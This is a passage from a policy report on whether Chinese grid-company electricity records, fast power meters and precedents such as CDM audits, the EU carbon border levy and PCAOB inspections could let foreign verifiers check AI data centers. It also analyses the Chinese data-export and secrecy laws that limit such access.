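| 60% | 65% | 66% |
| 80% | 81% | 83% |

Above 20 percent, the two sites were nearly indistinguishable by this measure. Both also had a daily pattern, because people submit training jobs and ask chatbots questions during the day. The pattern faded at 80 percent, when nearly all the servers were often busy and jobs had to wait.

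The simulated training site handled thousands of short jobs a day, unlike a site that trains one large model for months. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports power measurements from the training of a single language model. The chips drew steady power during training, except for sharp drops whenever the system saved a copy of the model.

Such drops are hard to see in 15-minute data. If a 100,000 kW site fell to 25,000 kW for one minute, the reading for that quarter-hour would be 95,000 kW. A five-second drop would lower the reading by only about 400 kW, and changes in the cooling load could easily hide that.

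Many companies use the same chips for both training and inference. Alibaba's fleet does training, inference and development, and Li found that its power use varied over a typical day by only about 6 percent of the average, from a low around 6 a.m. to a high around 5 p.m. A verifier who took a steady load as a sign of training could therefore mistake a mixed fleet for a training site. Li calculated the power from hourly job records rather than meters, and for 17 groups of servers rather than a single building, so individual sites may vary more.

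Li's results also show that a load profile can clearly reveal when computing capacity expands. The fleet's average power rose from 46.3 megawatts in the first week to 64.3 in the last, about six months later, in steps as Alibaba added capacity. If a declared data center's load rose by the same 39 percent without an announced expansion, a verifier would have good reason to ask for an inspection.

Electricity policy may also change when a facility uses power. Wang Hongzhi, head of the National Energy Administration, said the authorities encourage training runs at off-peak hours, according to China Daily's *AI rewiring how China's energy is managed* (2026). A training site that followed this advice might use more power at night, while an inference site would be busiest when its users were awake. A verifier could look for this difference, but the timing of power use would partly reflect electricity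 prices.

Fifteen-minute data can help test an operator's account of a site, but it can't prove what the site does. Suppose an operator says its data center answers questions from the public, but the load stays constant for three months, including over the Spring Festival holiday, and then falls by three quarters in an hour. A long training run would explain this better than public demand would, but a large batch of other work might too.

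### What a faster meter could show

When many chips train a model together, they calculate, then pause to exchange results, in a cycle that takes about a second. Inference usually lacks this cycle. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that grid monitoring has linked AI data centers to power oscillations at this rate.

The grid companies' standard interval data can't show this rhythm. Power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange, so a site that peaks at 100,000 kW might swing by 30,000 kW every second. A 15-minute reading averages about 900 of these cycles. Only an incomplete cycle at the end could affect the result, by at most

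30,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 33 kW

Even Southern Grid's minute-level data would average about 60 cycles per reading.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect the rhythm with a single meter for the whole site. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over half a second or less. That is at least 63 million readings a year, compared with 35,040 at 15-minute intervals.

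Their method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power oscillates at different frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. The training rhythm can speed up or slow down, so the method looks for a strong oscillation whose frequency changes only gradually. It scores each possible path through the frames:

score = (total strength along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

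An oscillation's strength is the logarithm of how far it stands out from others in the same frame. If a path has a total strength of 72 and changes frequency by 9 steps, its score is (72 − 9) ÷ 36 = 1.75. In one set of tests, a score above about 0.91 counted as training.

When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected it in at least 96 percent of five-minute periods and gave a false alarm in 1 percent of periods without a large training run. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent.

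A false alarm rate of 1 percent would mean nearly three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run, so Kimpson and colleagues also developed a test that combines results over time. It raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without such a run.

All of this data is simulated. The training model follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference model themselves and haven't tested the method at a real data center. Other regular loads could cause false alarms, including some kinds of inference and the chips' own power controls. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the rhythm alone wouldn't show whether a run was within the limit.

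A still faster instrument can examine individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power of one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The instrument takes nine billion readings in the time State Grid's standard meter takes one, but installing it requires access to the server.

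Scher and Thiergart thought a verifier would probably find it difficult to tell what kind of work a chip was doing from its power use if a well-resourced state were trying to cheat. They thought this might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the computer code and could match known tasks to their power use.

A verifier that wanted frequent readings would probably need to install its own meter at the site. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping one onto the supply cable, where the data center's operator can't control it. But a new meter can't show how power use rose and fell before it was installed, so the verifier would still need the grid company's records to see how much power the site used in that period.

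### Electricity the two companies don't sell

The figures for 2025 give a rough ceiling on how much electricity outside the five southern provinces never appears in State Grid's sales. We get it by subtracting the southern provinces' consumption and State Grid's sales from national consumption:

10.37 − 1.7 − 6.54 = 2.13 trillion kWh

The electricity missing from the sales figures is a fifth of national consumption, enough for about 2,400 data centers of 100,000 kW each. It includes everything used in western Inner Mongolia, power that companies generate for their own use, and line losses. Only a small part of it could plausibly be going to AI, but the sales figures can't show how much.

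A separate grid company, Inner Mongolia Power, would hold the readings for western Inner Mongolia, so an agreement that named only State Grid and Southern Grid would miss sites such as the data center in Ulanqab. China Daily reported that the government is placing national computing hubs near large wind and solar bases in the western provinces, so the territory could matter more for AI than its share of electricity consumption suggests. Adding Inner Mongolia Power to the agreement would close this gap if Beijing could make the company cooperate.

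**Captive plants and direct connections.** The owner of a captive plant can measure its output, but the public grid company may have no record of it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring fails if a site generates its electricity off the grid.

China is making such arrangements more common. Xinhua reporters Wang Yueyang and Dai Xiaohe wrote in June 2026 that the government adopted a policy in 2025 allowing a renewable plant to supply a single user directly, and expanded it in 2026 to let a plant supply several users. Wang Hongzhi has said that the government encourages data centers to connect directly to green power.

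The existing industrial projects are large. Wang and Dai describe a solar plant in Shandong that supplies an alumina factory and should produce more than 3 billion kWh a year when complete, as much as three or four of the 100,000 kW data centers use. In Chifeng, in eastern Inner Mongolia, a hydrogen and ammonia project gets all its electricity through a direct connection. Chifeng is in State Grid's territory, so even within that territory the company's sales records could miss most or all of a large site's consumption.

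Wang and Dai don't say who reads the meters on these lines. The plant's owner and the customer would both need readings to settle their accounts, and the grid company might have some if the plant also connects to the public grid. If there are several users, someone also has to divide the electricity among them. Industrial parks account for more than 66 percent of China's energy use, so direct connections to parks could eventually remove a large amount of consumption from the grid companies' sales records.

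If a site uses its own solar power as well as grid power, its grid record would give a misleading picture of its load. Suppose a data center draws a steady 100,000 kW and its solar plant supplies 60,000 kW of that at midday. The grid company's meter would show 40,000 kW at midday and 100,000 kW at night. A verifier would need readings from both supplies to see that the data center's load was constant.

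### Electricity the companies sell to an intermediary

The 2.13 trillion kWh doesn't include power that State Grid sells to an intermediary, whose own customers may be missing from the company's records.

**Local distribution networks.** China allows companies other than the two main grid companies to build and run some local networks. Zhou and colleagues expect these operators to hold their customers' consumption data. The main grid company could still meter the power entering a network, but a data center would be only part of that total. Zhou and colleagues don't estimate how much electricity these networks carry. A verifier would need a list of the networks to tell whether this gap in the main grid companies' records was serious.

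Colocation data centers rent space or computing capacity to several customers and typically range from 500 to 20,000 kW, according to Vercellino and colleagues. The grid company may record only the whole building's electricity use. The data center's operator may meter each customer for billing, but operators often know little about how much power individual racks or servers use.

If ten tenants in a building each draw 1,000 kW, the grid company sees one 10,000 kW customer. One tenant could have 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough to need a license under Aguirre's proposal, while the other nine run ordinary websites. The verifier could find the building from the grid company's record, but would need the landlord's records or an inspection to find the tenant.

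**Military sites.** A military site that buys electricity from the public grid needs a meter, so the provincial grid company would normally have some record of its use. The military would hold any readings from generators or meters inside the site. Civilian grid staff might not know what the electricity was for, and the government could refuse to disclose even the total on security grounds. The size of this gap would depend mainly on whether an agreement covered military computing.

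### More holders as the retail market opens

If retailers come to hold their own customers' records, as Zhou and colleagues expect, the grid companies will no longer have data on every customer. A verifier searching a province for undeclared data centers might then have to send dozens of requests instead of one, to the grid company, several local networks and every retailer with large customers. If one of them refused, the search would miss its customers.

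Zhou and colleagues describe methods that could let these companies analyze their data together without sharing the readings. In federated learning, each company trains a statistical model on its own records and sends only the model's settings to a central system, which combines them. A verifier could propose such a system to look for load profiles typical of data centers, but would still need the name and address of each match. An agreement could avoid depending on future market rules by requiring the grid companies to keep a complete copy of every large customer's readings, whichever retailer the customer chose.

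## When Chinese law lets electricity records leave the country

Chinese authorities publish electricity totals that anyone abroad can read. The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) reports that internet data services used 89.2 billion kWh in the first ten months of 2026, 40.8 percent (about 26 billion kWh) more than a year earlier. Their average load was about 12.2 million kW, equal to the combined load of 122 of the 100,000 kW data centers in the earlier examples.

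Several overlapping laws apply to a verifier who wants the readings from one of those sites. The broadest is the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021.

### Requests from foreign courts and agencies

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored on the mainland to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) renders the law's definition of data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. The article has no exception for harmless records, so it covers a single monthly electricity bill as well as a year of interval data. It also binds multinational companies in China, according to the law firm Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021).

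A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious. Even the higher fine is small for a large data center. At half a yuan per kWh, the 100,000 kW site spends 5 million yuan on electricity in about four days. Authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licenses, and can fine the responsible managers up to 500,000 yuan each. These penalties are more likely to deter people.

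The law doesn't define "law enforcement body", so it is unclear whether Article 36 covers a verifier of an AI agreement. A foreign agency investigating smuggled chips is plainly a law enforcement body. An international inspectorate doesn't belong to any one foreign country and may have no power to punish anybody. An auditing firm is private, but it might pass the record to the government that hired it.

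In 2021, the law firm Jones Day thought the rule might extend even to foreign parties collecting evidence for civil disputes, and expected the government to issue more detailed rules. The Chambers legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* still described the ban in general terms, with approval required from "the competent authority". A cautious grid company would assume that the rule applies and ask Beijing for approval.

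A foreign government could instead try to compel disclosure under its own law, for example by threatening a Chinese cloud company's overseas business. Chambers notes that the Ministry of Commerce has separate rules to counter foreign laws that it believes should not apply in China. The company could then face conflicting demands from the two governments.

### Whether a load profile is important data

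Even if Article 36 doesn't apply, a record's contents might still prevent its export. The Data Security Law requires regulators to draw up catalogs of important data. Such data needs a government security assessment before it goes abroad. Core data, a more strictly regulated category, covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy.

The main rules for electricity are the energy regulator's trial measures on data security, which took effect on 1 July 2026. China Energy News (2025) reported that they are the first to apply the Data Security Law to the energy industry. They will last five years, according to *China Releases Trial Measures on Data Security Management in the Energy Sector*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

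The measures cover data from energy consumption as well as production, so they include meter readings. An English version in GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2025) divides energy data into three grades:

- Important data concerns particular fields, groups or regions, or reaches a certain accuracy and scale, and could directly harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if it leaked or somebody tampered with it.
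- Core data is important data with especially wide coverage, high accuracy, large scale or depth, whose illegal use or sharing could directly affect political security.
- General data is everything else.

Data that affects only one organization or individual generally does not count as important data. This is the best argument for letting a single data center's load profile leave the country, because its disclosure could hurt mainly the data center itself. An official could reply that the site trains AI models for the government or supplies computing to a whole region, so its load reveals more than one company's affairs.

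The argument weakens as the request grows. A search for undeclared sites requires a province-wide list of large customers, with names and readings for every quarter-hour. Such coverage, accuracy and scale raise a record's grade.

Location could also raise the data's grade. On 30 June 2026 the energy regulator released a guide to grading energy data, according to Trivium China's *State releases new data classifications for energy industry* (2026). SMM's *Hydrogen Energy Incorporated into Primary Energy Data Classification* (2026), a commentary from a metals market news service, describes how the guide treats hydrogen. The location of a hydrogen plant or refueling station is important data if the coordinates are accurate to within 100 meters. The guide also protects the electricity load data of projects that make hydrogen with wind and solar power, with the most protection for the largest projects.

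SMM's commentary doesn't cover data centers, so it doesn't establish how their data would be graded. But it shows that the regulator is willing to restrict the load data of particular large electricity users. A similar 100-meter rule for data centers would be a problem for a verifier, because a load profile is of little use without the site's location. Under the measures, a company that can't easily separate data of different grades must protect all of it at the highest grade, so adding precise coordinates to an otherwise general file could raise the whole file to the important grade. A verifier might avoid this by replacing the coordinates with a site number agreed in advance with the other side.

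Grid companies have a large say in how their data is graded. Each local company lists the data it considers important and sends the list to the provincial energy department and to its head office, which review it and forward it to the National Energy Administration. Officials then tell the company which data they have confirmed as important or core. The lists describe the data's type, scale, accuracy and any transfers abroad, but don't contain the data itself. A negotiator could ask to see the relevant entries before agreeing on which records China will supply.

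Chinese officials' concern about leaks has some basis. China Energy News describes three cases, without naming the companies. In the first, someone leaked a coal mine's underground safety data and used it to spread alarm, and the mine had to close at a cost of millions of yuan a day. In the second, attackers used leaked engineering data from one power plant to break into several plants and caused a large regional blackout. In the third, a competitor stole chemical formulas. None of these cases involved a customer's meter readings, and it is hard to see how anyone could cause a blackout with last year's load profile of a data center. A live feed from every large site in a region would be more sensitive, since an attacker could use it to choose a moment when the grid was under strain.

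### How an export is approved

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the security assessment for data exports. It eased the rules in March 2024. A company doesn't need to apply for an assessment of its data as important data unless a regulator has told the company that the data is important or has publicly listed that kind of data. The State Council repeated this in its network data regulations, which took effect in January 2025.

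This default helps a verifier but is hard to check, because a regulator can make data important by privately notifying the grid company. The Ministry of Commerce (2025) applies the same principle in a list of restricted exports for the credit-reporting industry, where important data includes anything the regulator has published or notified companies about. A foreign verifier might therefore not learn that a load profile is important data until the grid company refuses to hand it over.

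A company generally needs an assessment if, since 1 January of the current year, it has sent abroad ordinary personal information on more than 1 million people or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Below the 1 million limit, it can often use a standard contract or a certificate instead. These limits would matter mainly for a search that included household accounts.

The export rules can apply even if the database stays in China. A draft guide for the car industry, *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025版）*, counts data as exported when a foreign organization or person searches, retrieves or downloads it from a server in China. Under that definition, a verifier that logged in to a grid company's database from Geneva would be receiving an export. It is less clear whether the data would count as exported if the verifier's inspectors read it on a screen in Beijing. Article 36 could apply in either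 case, because it restricts giving data to a foreign body and doesn't mention where that body's staff are.

Critical infrastructure operators, organizations whose computer systems the authorities consider vital, have extra duties. Energy is one of the listed sectors. The Cybersecurity Law, whose amendments took effect in January 2026, requires these operators to store personal information and important data within China. To send any of it abroad, they must show a genuine business need and normally pass an assessment. The car guide requires them to seek an assessment before exporting any personal information, however few people it concerns.

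The two grid companies would be obvious candidates for this status, and large cloud companies might have it too. Even then, the status would affect a data center's load profile only if officials had graded the profile as important.

Some cities, including Shanghai, have tried to make data exports easier. Shanghai uses a negative list, which names the data that needs official clearance and lets companies export the rest more freely. The city's trial rules, *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, apply to organizations registered and exporting data there, so State Grid's Shanghai company could in principle use them. But national regulators' rules take precedence, and the energy measures require an assessment for important data. Shanghai's list could reduce a verifier's paperwork for general data, but it wouldn't override the energy regulator's restrictions on a record.

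### Secrets and espionage

A record can also be a state secret. The energy measures apply the State Secrets Law to data that becomes secret only when combined with other data. One data center's load might be an ordinary business record, but the loads of every AI site in the country would give a fair estimate of national computing capacity. A grid employee who exported the records one site at a time might not know when the collection had become secret.

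In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced the American geologist Xue Feng to eight years in prison for obtaining a commercial database of Chinese oil wells for an American consulting company. The case concerned oil and predates all the data laws described here, but it shows the risk of treating an energy database as an ordinary purchase.

The Counter-Espionage Law adds to that risk. Since July 2023, its definition of espionage has included acting on behalf of a foreign organization to steal, buy or illegally provide documents and data that relate to national security and interests, even if they aren't state secrets. The law doesn't list which data qualifies, so a private investigator who paid a grid employee for a data center's readings could be accused of espionage.

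Separate rules generally require foreign organizations to commission market research through a licensed Chinese agency. A verifier that sent its own questionnaire on electricity use to hundreds of data centers might need such an agency, which would have to consider all the other laws before passing on the answers.

### Three ways to ask for the same record

A verifier that wants the 2026 load profile of a 100,000 kW data center in Guizhou could ask Southern Grid's company there, ask the data center for its own copy, or try to buy the information.

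When a verifier asks the grid company for a record, the company needs approval under Article 36 if the verifier counts as a foreign enforcement body, whatever the record's grade. If officials have graded the record important, the company also needs an export assessment. If the verifier falls outside Article 36 and the record is general data, the data laws contain no clear ban, though the supply contract or the data center's trade secrets might still be an obstacle.

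The company would have little reason to rely on that reading of the law. It gains nothing by helping the verifier, and its managers would be penalized if the reading were wrong. They would probably refer the request to higher authorities even if the law didn't require it.

**Asking the data center.** The operator already has its bills and may have its own meter readings. It may also have a right to obtain the grid company's record, as the registration guidelines for data property suggest. But that right wouldn't by itself allow the operator to export the record, and Article 36 applies to the operator as well as to Southern Grid.

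Different rules may apply to the data center operator's copy, because the energy measures cover organizations in the energy industry and a data center operator isn't one. JETRO lists separate trial measures that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in December 2022 for its own sectors, and a data center would more naturally fall under those. Two regulators could therefore give the same quarter-hour reading different grades.

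This route is the easiest of the three to use lawfully on a small scale. A Chinese subsidiary that sends 12 monthly electricity bills to its foreign parent for a carbon report is unlikely to be exporting important data, and the parent isn't an enforcement body. The legality is less certain if the parent gives the bills to a foreign government.

A verifier couldn't easily buy a data product anonymously, because a data exchange has to ask the seller where its data came from, verify the identities of both parties and keep records of the sale. An exchange that doesn't do this faces a fine of up to ten times its unlawful gains. Using a Chinese company as a front would invite an espionage investigation.

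An openly foreign buyer could still buy the data only if the export rules allowed the sale. JETRO warns Japanese companies that even data published on government platforms may have to go through export procedures if it includes important data or personal information. It also found that the Beijing and Shenzhen data exchanges were exploring cross-border trade. But the first national pilot projects for trusted data spaces were all for cities, industries or companies, and cross-border projects existed only as isolated local trials.

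A score or summary would be easier to export than the readings behind it, because it reveals less.

| Request | Article 36 approval | Export assessment | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the grid company | Needed if the verifier is a foreign judicial or enforcement body | Needed if the record is important data | The record's grade, and the verifier's legal status |
| To the data center | The same | The same | Which regulator grades the operator's copy |
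| Through a data exchange | The same, if the buyer is such a body or acts for one | Depends on what the product contains | Whether a product made from restricted readings is itself restricted |

In all three cases, a finding that the record is a state secret would override the other answers.

### What an official agreement could change

These laws restrict companies and customers, but the Chinese government can approve a transfer. One could conclude that a site's record can leave China only through an official agreement.

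The wording of the Data Security Law mostly supports this conclusion. Under Article 36, Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data according to the treaties and agreements China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. If China signed an AI agreement that called for electricity records, the authorities would have a legal basis for approving requests for them. The law also directs the state to help make international rules on data security.

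The government can also get the record from the grid company. Article 35 requires organizations to cooperate when police and state security agencies lawfully obtain data for national security or a criminal investigation, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. That power wouldn't automatically cover checking compliance with a treaty, but the government could pass a rule extending it or, because it owns the company, instruct it to hand over the record.

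The energy measures also make it easier to give core data to a government agency than to another company. If a company's transfers of core data to other organizations in a calendar year could reach 30 percent of what it held at the end of the previous year, the National Energy Administration must organize a risk assessment. Smaller transfers go to the provincial energy department for a first assessment. Transfers connected with a government agency's lawful duties are exempt from both procedures.

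But approval from "the state" could mean several decisions, and Article 36 doesn't specify which authority gives it. The internet regulator runs export assessments, the energy regulator confirms the grades, and secrecy officials can classify a record. Any of them might object to a transfer that China's foreign ministry had promised. The government can also hold a data security review of anything that may affect national security, and the outcome is final.

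These laws also bind government officials. The Data Security Law requires agencies to protect trade secrets they learn in their work and forbids them to pass such data on illegally. An official in Guizhou who sent a load profile to a foreign inspector without authority could be punished, just as a Southern Grid employee could. An agreement on access would therefore need to name the Chinese body that approves transfers, state whether the verifier falls under Article 36, and specify the grade of each kind of record.

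An agreement to share these records would also need lasting approval. If 100 declared data centers each sent a record every month and each record needed separate approval, the authorities would have 1,200 decisions to make a year and could delay any of them. Article 36 doesn't mention standing approval or rule it out. Export assessments are valid for three years and can be extended, so a ten-year agreement that relied on them would need several renewals. At each renewal, Beijing could lawfully stop the flow of records without formally leaving the agreement.

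If the United States asked for the load profiles of Chinese data centers, it would probably have to give more to get them, because China could ask for those of American data centers in return. The Data Security Law also lets China respond in kind to countries that discriminate against it in data trade or technology. A dispute over chips or cloud services could therefore spread to the verification arrangements.

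The two sides might also disagree about whether a security review should come before access is guaranteed. According to JETRO, Japan's approach to cross-border business data starts by setting up ways to build trust, while China insists on a security assessment first. If China applied its approach to an AI agreement, officials would examine each set of records before releasing it. A verifier would want a right of access fixed in advance, because officials who can inspect records before deciding whether to release them can withhold any that show a violation.

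An operator can probably still share electricity records informally by sending ordinary bills to a foreign parent or customer. But the laws rule out an independent source inside the grid company, because an engineer who noticed that the record sent to the verifier differed from the one in the master station would risk prison by reporting it abroad.

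## When foreigners have obtained Chinese electricity or company records

Foreigners have several times obtained records from Chinese companies with Beijing's approval. In one case, under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the records included the monthly electricity use of a single named site. The CDM was a United Nations scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Projects in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided, and richer countries bought the credits to meet their emission targets.

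### Wind farms and the Clean Development Mechanism

A Chinese wind farm earned credits because its electricity replaced power that would have come largely from coal:

credits = net electricity supplied to the grid × emission factor

Net electricity is what the farm sent to the grid minus what it drew from the grid to run its turbines and offices. The emission factor is an estimate of how much carbon dioxide the grid's other plants emit per megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kWh). The farm's income from credits therefore depended on an electricity meter in China, and the buyers needed someone to check it.

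Wind, hydro, solar and geothermal projects all used the same method, ACM0002. The UN's climate change body, the UNFCCC, issued a version in November 2007 that required project owners to measure their output hourly, record it monthly and check it against sales receipts. They also had to use calibrated instruments and keep the data for at least two years after the project stopped earning credits. An accredited auditor examined the records before the UN issued any credits.

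The *Verification and Certification Report* (2008) by SGS, an inspection company, describes one such audit, under an earlier version of the method. SGS examined a 58-turbine, 49,300 kW wind farm in Taonan, in the northeastern province of Jilin. Its owner was part of Datang, a state-owned power generator. The other participant was a firm acting for Austria's environment ministry, so a foreign government was relying on the readings.

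The wind farm's staff read the meter at the substation by hand every hour. Each month they added up the electricity sent out and reported the total to the grid company, which had read the same meter remotely. If the figures agreed, the grid company issued a transaction note and the wind farm invoiced the company. The grid company billed the wind farm separately for the electricity it took from the grid.

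Two assessors from SGS's China office visited on 4 December 2007. They interviewed staff and checked the meter readings, transaction notes, invoices and calibration certificates. For the period from 1 December 2006 to 24 November 2007, they confirmed these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sent to the grid | 101,010,000 kWh |
| Taken from the grid | 322,344 kWh |
| Net electricity supplied | 100,687,656 kWh |
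| Emission factor | 0.929 tonnes per MWh |
| Credits | 93,539 |

The 322,344 kWh figure is the most relevant to a verifier of an AI agreement because it measures consumption. The report lists it month by month for a named site, and SGS checked it against the grid company's bills. The wind farm drew only about 37 kW on average, but the same kind of record for a data center would let a verifier track its monthly consumption.

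SGS asked for several missing documents, including a bill from November 2006 and the grid company's official transaction notes. It also asked for proof that the wind farm hadn't used its emergency supply, a separate line with its own meter. The local agricultural power bureau supplied a signed statement dated three days after the visit. A verifier would face the same problem at a data center with several supply lines, and would want readings from the additional lines' meters as well as a statement that those lines hadn't been used.

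The assessors also found that someone had typed 11,880 kWh instead of 11,088 for the electricity the farm drew in April 2007. SGS corrected the 792 kWh error, which was worth less than one credit. But every monthly figure for electricity sent out is a multiple of 10,000 kWh, so these figures were apparently rounded. Rounding to the nearest 10,000 can change a month's figure by up to 5,000 kWh, about six times that error. SGS's table of verified results also gives the wrong start dates for January and February.

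A more serious weakness is that all these documents relied on the same meter, so they would match even if the meter was wrong. Jilin's provincial power company had calibrated it, with authorization from the province's quality supervision bureau. SGS checked the certificate and the authorization, so it relied largely on the power company and the Chinese authorities for assurance that the meter was accurate.

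The sales receipts were still useful evidence because a higher reading earned the wind farm more money at the grid company's expense. If the two companies had invented 10 million kWh of sales, the extra 9,290 credits would have been worth 929,000 yuan at 100 yuan each. But at half a yuan per kWh, the grid company would have had to pay 5 million yuan for electricity it never received. The wind farm could have secretly returned the money, but both companies would then have needed false accounts.

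The project's consultant hired the auditor, SGS, so SGS's client had an interest in the result. In September 2009, the CDM's executive board suspended SGS's accreditation because of problems with the company's procedures, but later restored it. Auditors could also be careless about meters. In a review of another CDM project, the UNFCCC asked the auditor to explain why two new meters were of accuracy class 0.5 when the monitoring plan required 0.5S. Both classes allow an error of about half a percent at normal loads, but a 0.5S meter must also stay accurate at much lower loads.

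Accurate readings could still produce too many credits if the emission factor was too high. CDM Watch's *Comments on the proposed CDM project* (2010), which the campaign group Noe21 prepared, concerns a wind farm in Inner Mongolia that was expected to supply 115,500 MWh and earn 121,829 credits a year. That is 1.05 credits per MWh, about 14 percent more than the Taonan project, which supplied a different regional grid.

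A project also had to show that it needed the income from credits to go ahead. In late 2009, the board refused to register ten Chinese wind farms because it suspected that the government had lowered the price of wind power to make them look unprofitable. If the suspicion was right, the government had influenced the number of credits without altering any meter readings. A verifier of an AI agreement could avoid such disputes by relying on measured quantities, such as a site's electricity use, rather than estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

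A later version of the method, the CDM's *Grid connected electricity generation from renewable sources* (2023), has a cautious rule for using a site's past records. When an owner refurbishes an existing plant, only part of its output counts:

eligible output = this year's output − (past average + standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much output normally varies from year to year. If a plant averaged 80,000 MWh with a standard deviation of 5,000 and now produces 100,000, it earns credits for 15,000 MWh instead of 20,000. The owner must use at least five calendar years of history. A verifier could use the same calculation to decide when a declared data center's consumption has risen enough to need an explanation, although few new data centers would have five years of records.

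### The European Union's carbon border levy

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the emissions from producing cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity abroad. Its definitive phase, in which importers have to pay, began in January 2026.

Importers of cement and fertilizers must include the emissions from generating the electricity that the factory used, but importers of aluminium, hydrogen and nearly all iron and steel products don't have to. The levy therefore gives European customers no reason to ask how much electricity an aluminium smelter uses, even though smelters use a vast amount.

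Where electricity does count, the calculation is

indirect emissions = electricity used to make the goods × emission factor

If a cement works uses 100 kWh per tonne and the emission factor is 0.6 kilograms per kWh, each tonne of cement has 60 kilograms of indirect emissions. For 10,000 tonnes of exports, the factory would need to account for 1 million kWh. This single annual figure for one product contains far less information than a load profile.

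The factory's owner supplies the data, and an accredited verifier checks it. Verifiers must visit the site in person in the first year but may make virtual visits later, according to CMS's *CBAM implementation package published and proposals for future expansion*. State Grid does not need to send anything abroad if the factory's own bills and meters are enough. Chinese exporters benefit because accurate data can reduce what their European customers pay.

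Owners can also keep their records private. An importer without verified data can use official default values for emissions, which for most goods include a mark-up. For example, if a tonne of cement causes 0.8 tonnes of emissions, the default is 1 tonne and the levy is 80 euros per tonne of emissions, keeping the data private costs an extra 16 euros per tonne of cement. An exporter may well accept that cost, and the EU still collects the levy. A verifier of an AI agreement would have more trouble using this approach, because a cautious estimate of a data center's computing doesn't show whether it broke a limit.

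Importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, unless they import electricity or hydrogen. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that this threshold should keep at least 99 percent of emissions within the levy while reportedly exempting 90 percent of operators. An importer can't avoid the levy by splitting its purchases, because the regulation from the Council of the EU counts all of the importer's purchases in a calendar year. A company that buys 40 tonnes in spring and 20 in autumn must declare all 60. A similar rule for AI could add together the data centers that one company controls.

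It is too early to tell how willingly Chinese factories will share verified data under the definitive rules. The first declarations, for goods imported in 2026, aren't due until 30 September 2027, according to ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets. The European Commission has already proposed further rules to stop companies avoiding the levy.

### Audit papers and the threat of delisting

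The United States obtained more sensitive company records by threatening to exclude Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit US-listed companies. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers (the notes, copies and test results that support an audit opinion). The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years the Chinese authorities obstructed its work in mainland China and Hong Kong.

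In 2020, the US Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) couldn't fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. An agreement on inspections could save about 200 Chinese companies from delisting, according to the National Law Review. The PCAOB signed one with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022.

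The agreement had to let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. It also had to let PCAOB staff see complete working papers, keep whatever information they needed, and interview anyone involved in the audits. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* on the agreement called it only a first step and said the real test would come when inspectors started work.

More than 30 staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. The PCAOB deliberately chose from the types of audit that Beijing had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. It started with five and added three during the inspection, one because of information a firm disclosed on the first day.

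According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results, inspectors read thousands of pages, and the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. To test whether it could take records away, the PCAOB requested one batch halfway through the inspections and another at the end, and the authorities handed over both on time. On 15 December 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing inspections, which removed the immediate threat of delisting.

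PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC. The PCAOB's chair said when the reports came out that such high rates are common in first inspections around the world.

The PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023) describes one deficiency that would also matter for electricity records. To find out whether anyone could change a client's computer systems without approval, KPMG Huazhen checked a sample from a list of changes, but it didn't check that the list was complete. An unapproved change left off the list could never have appeared in the sample. A verifier that chose sites from State Grid's list of large customers, or edits from its log of corrected readings, could make the same mistake.

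The inspectors' "complete access" covered everything the auditor had kept, but gave them no direct access to the audited company's managers or accounting records. The PCAOB therefore often couldn't tell whether a company's accounts were wrong or the auditor had merely failed to check them properly. A verifier in the same position could read an inspector's notes on State Grid's database, but couldn't see the database itself.

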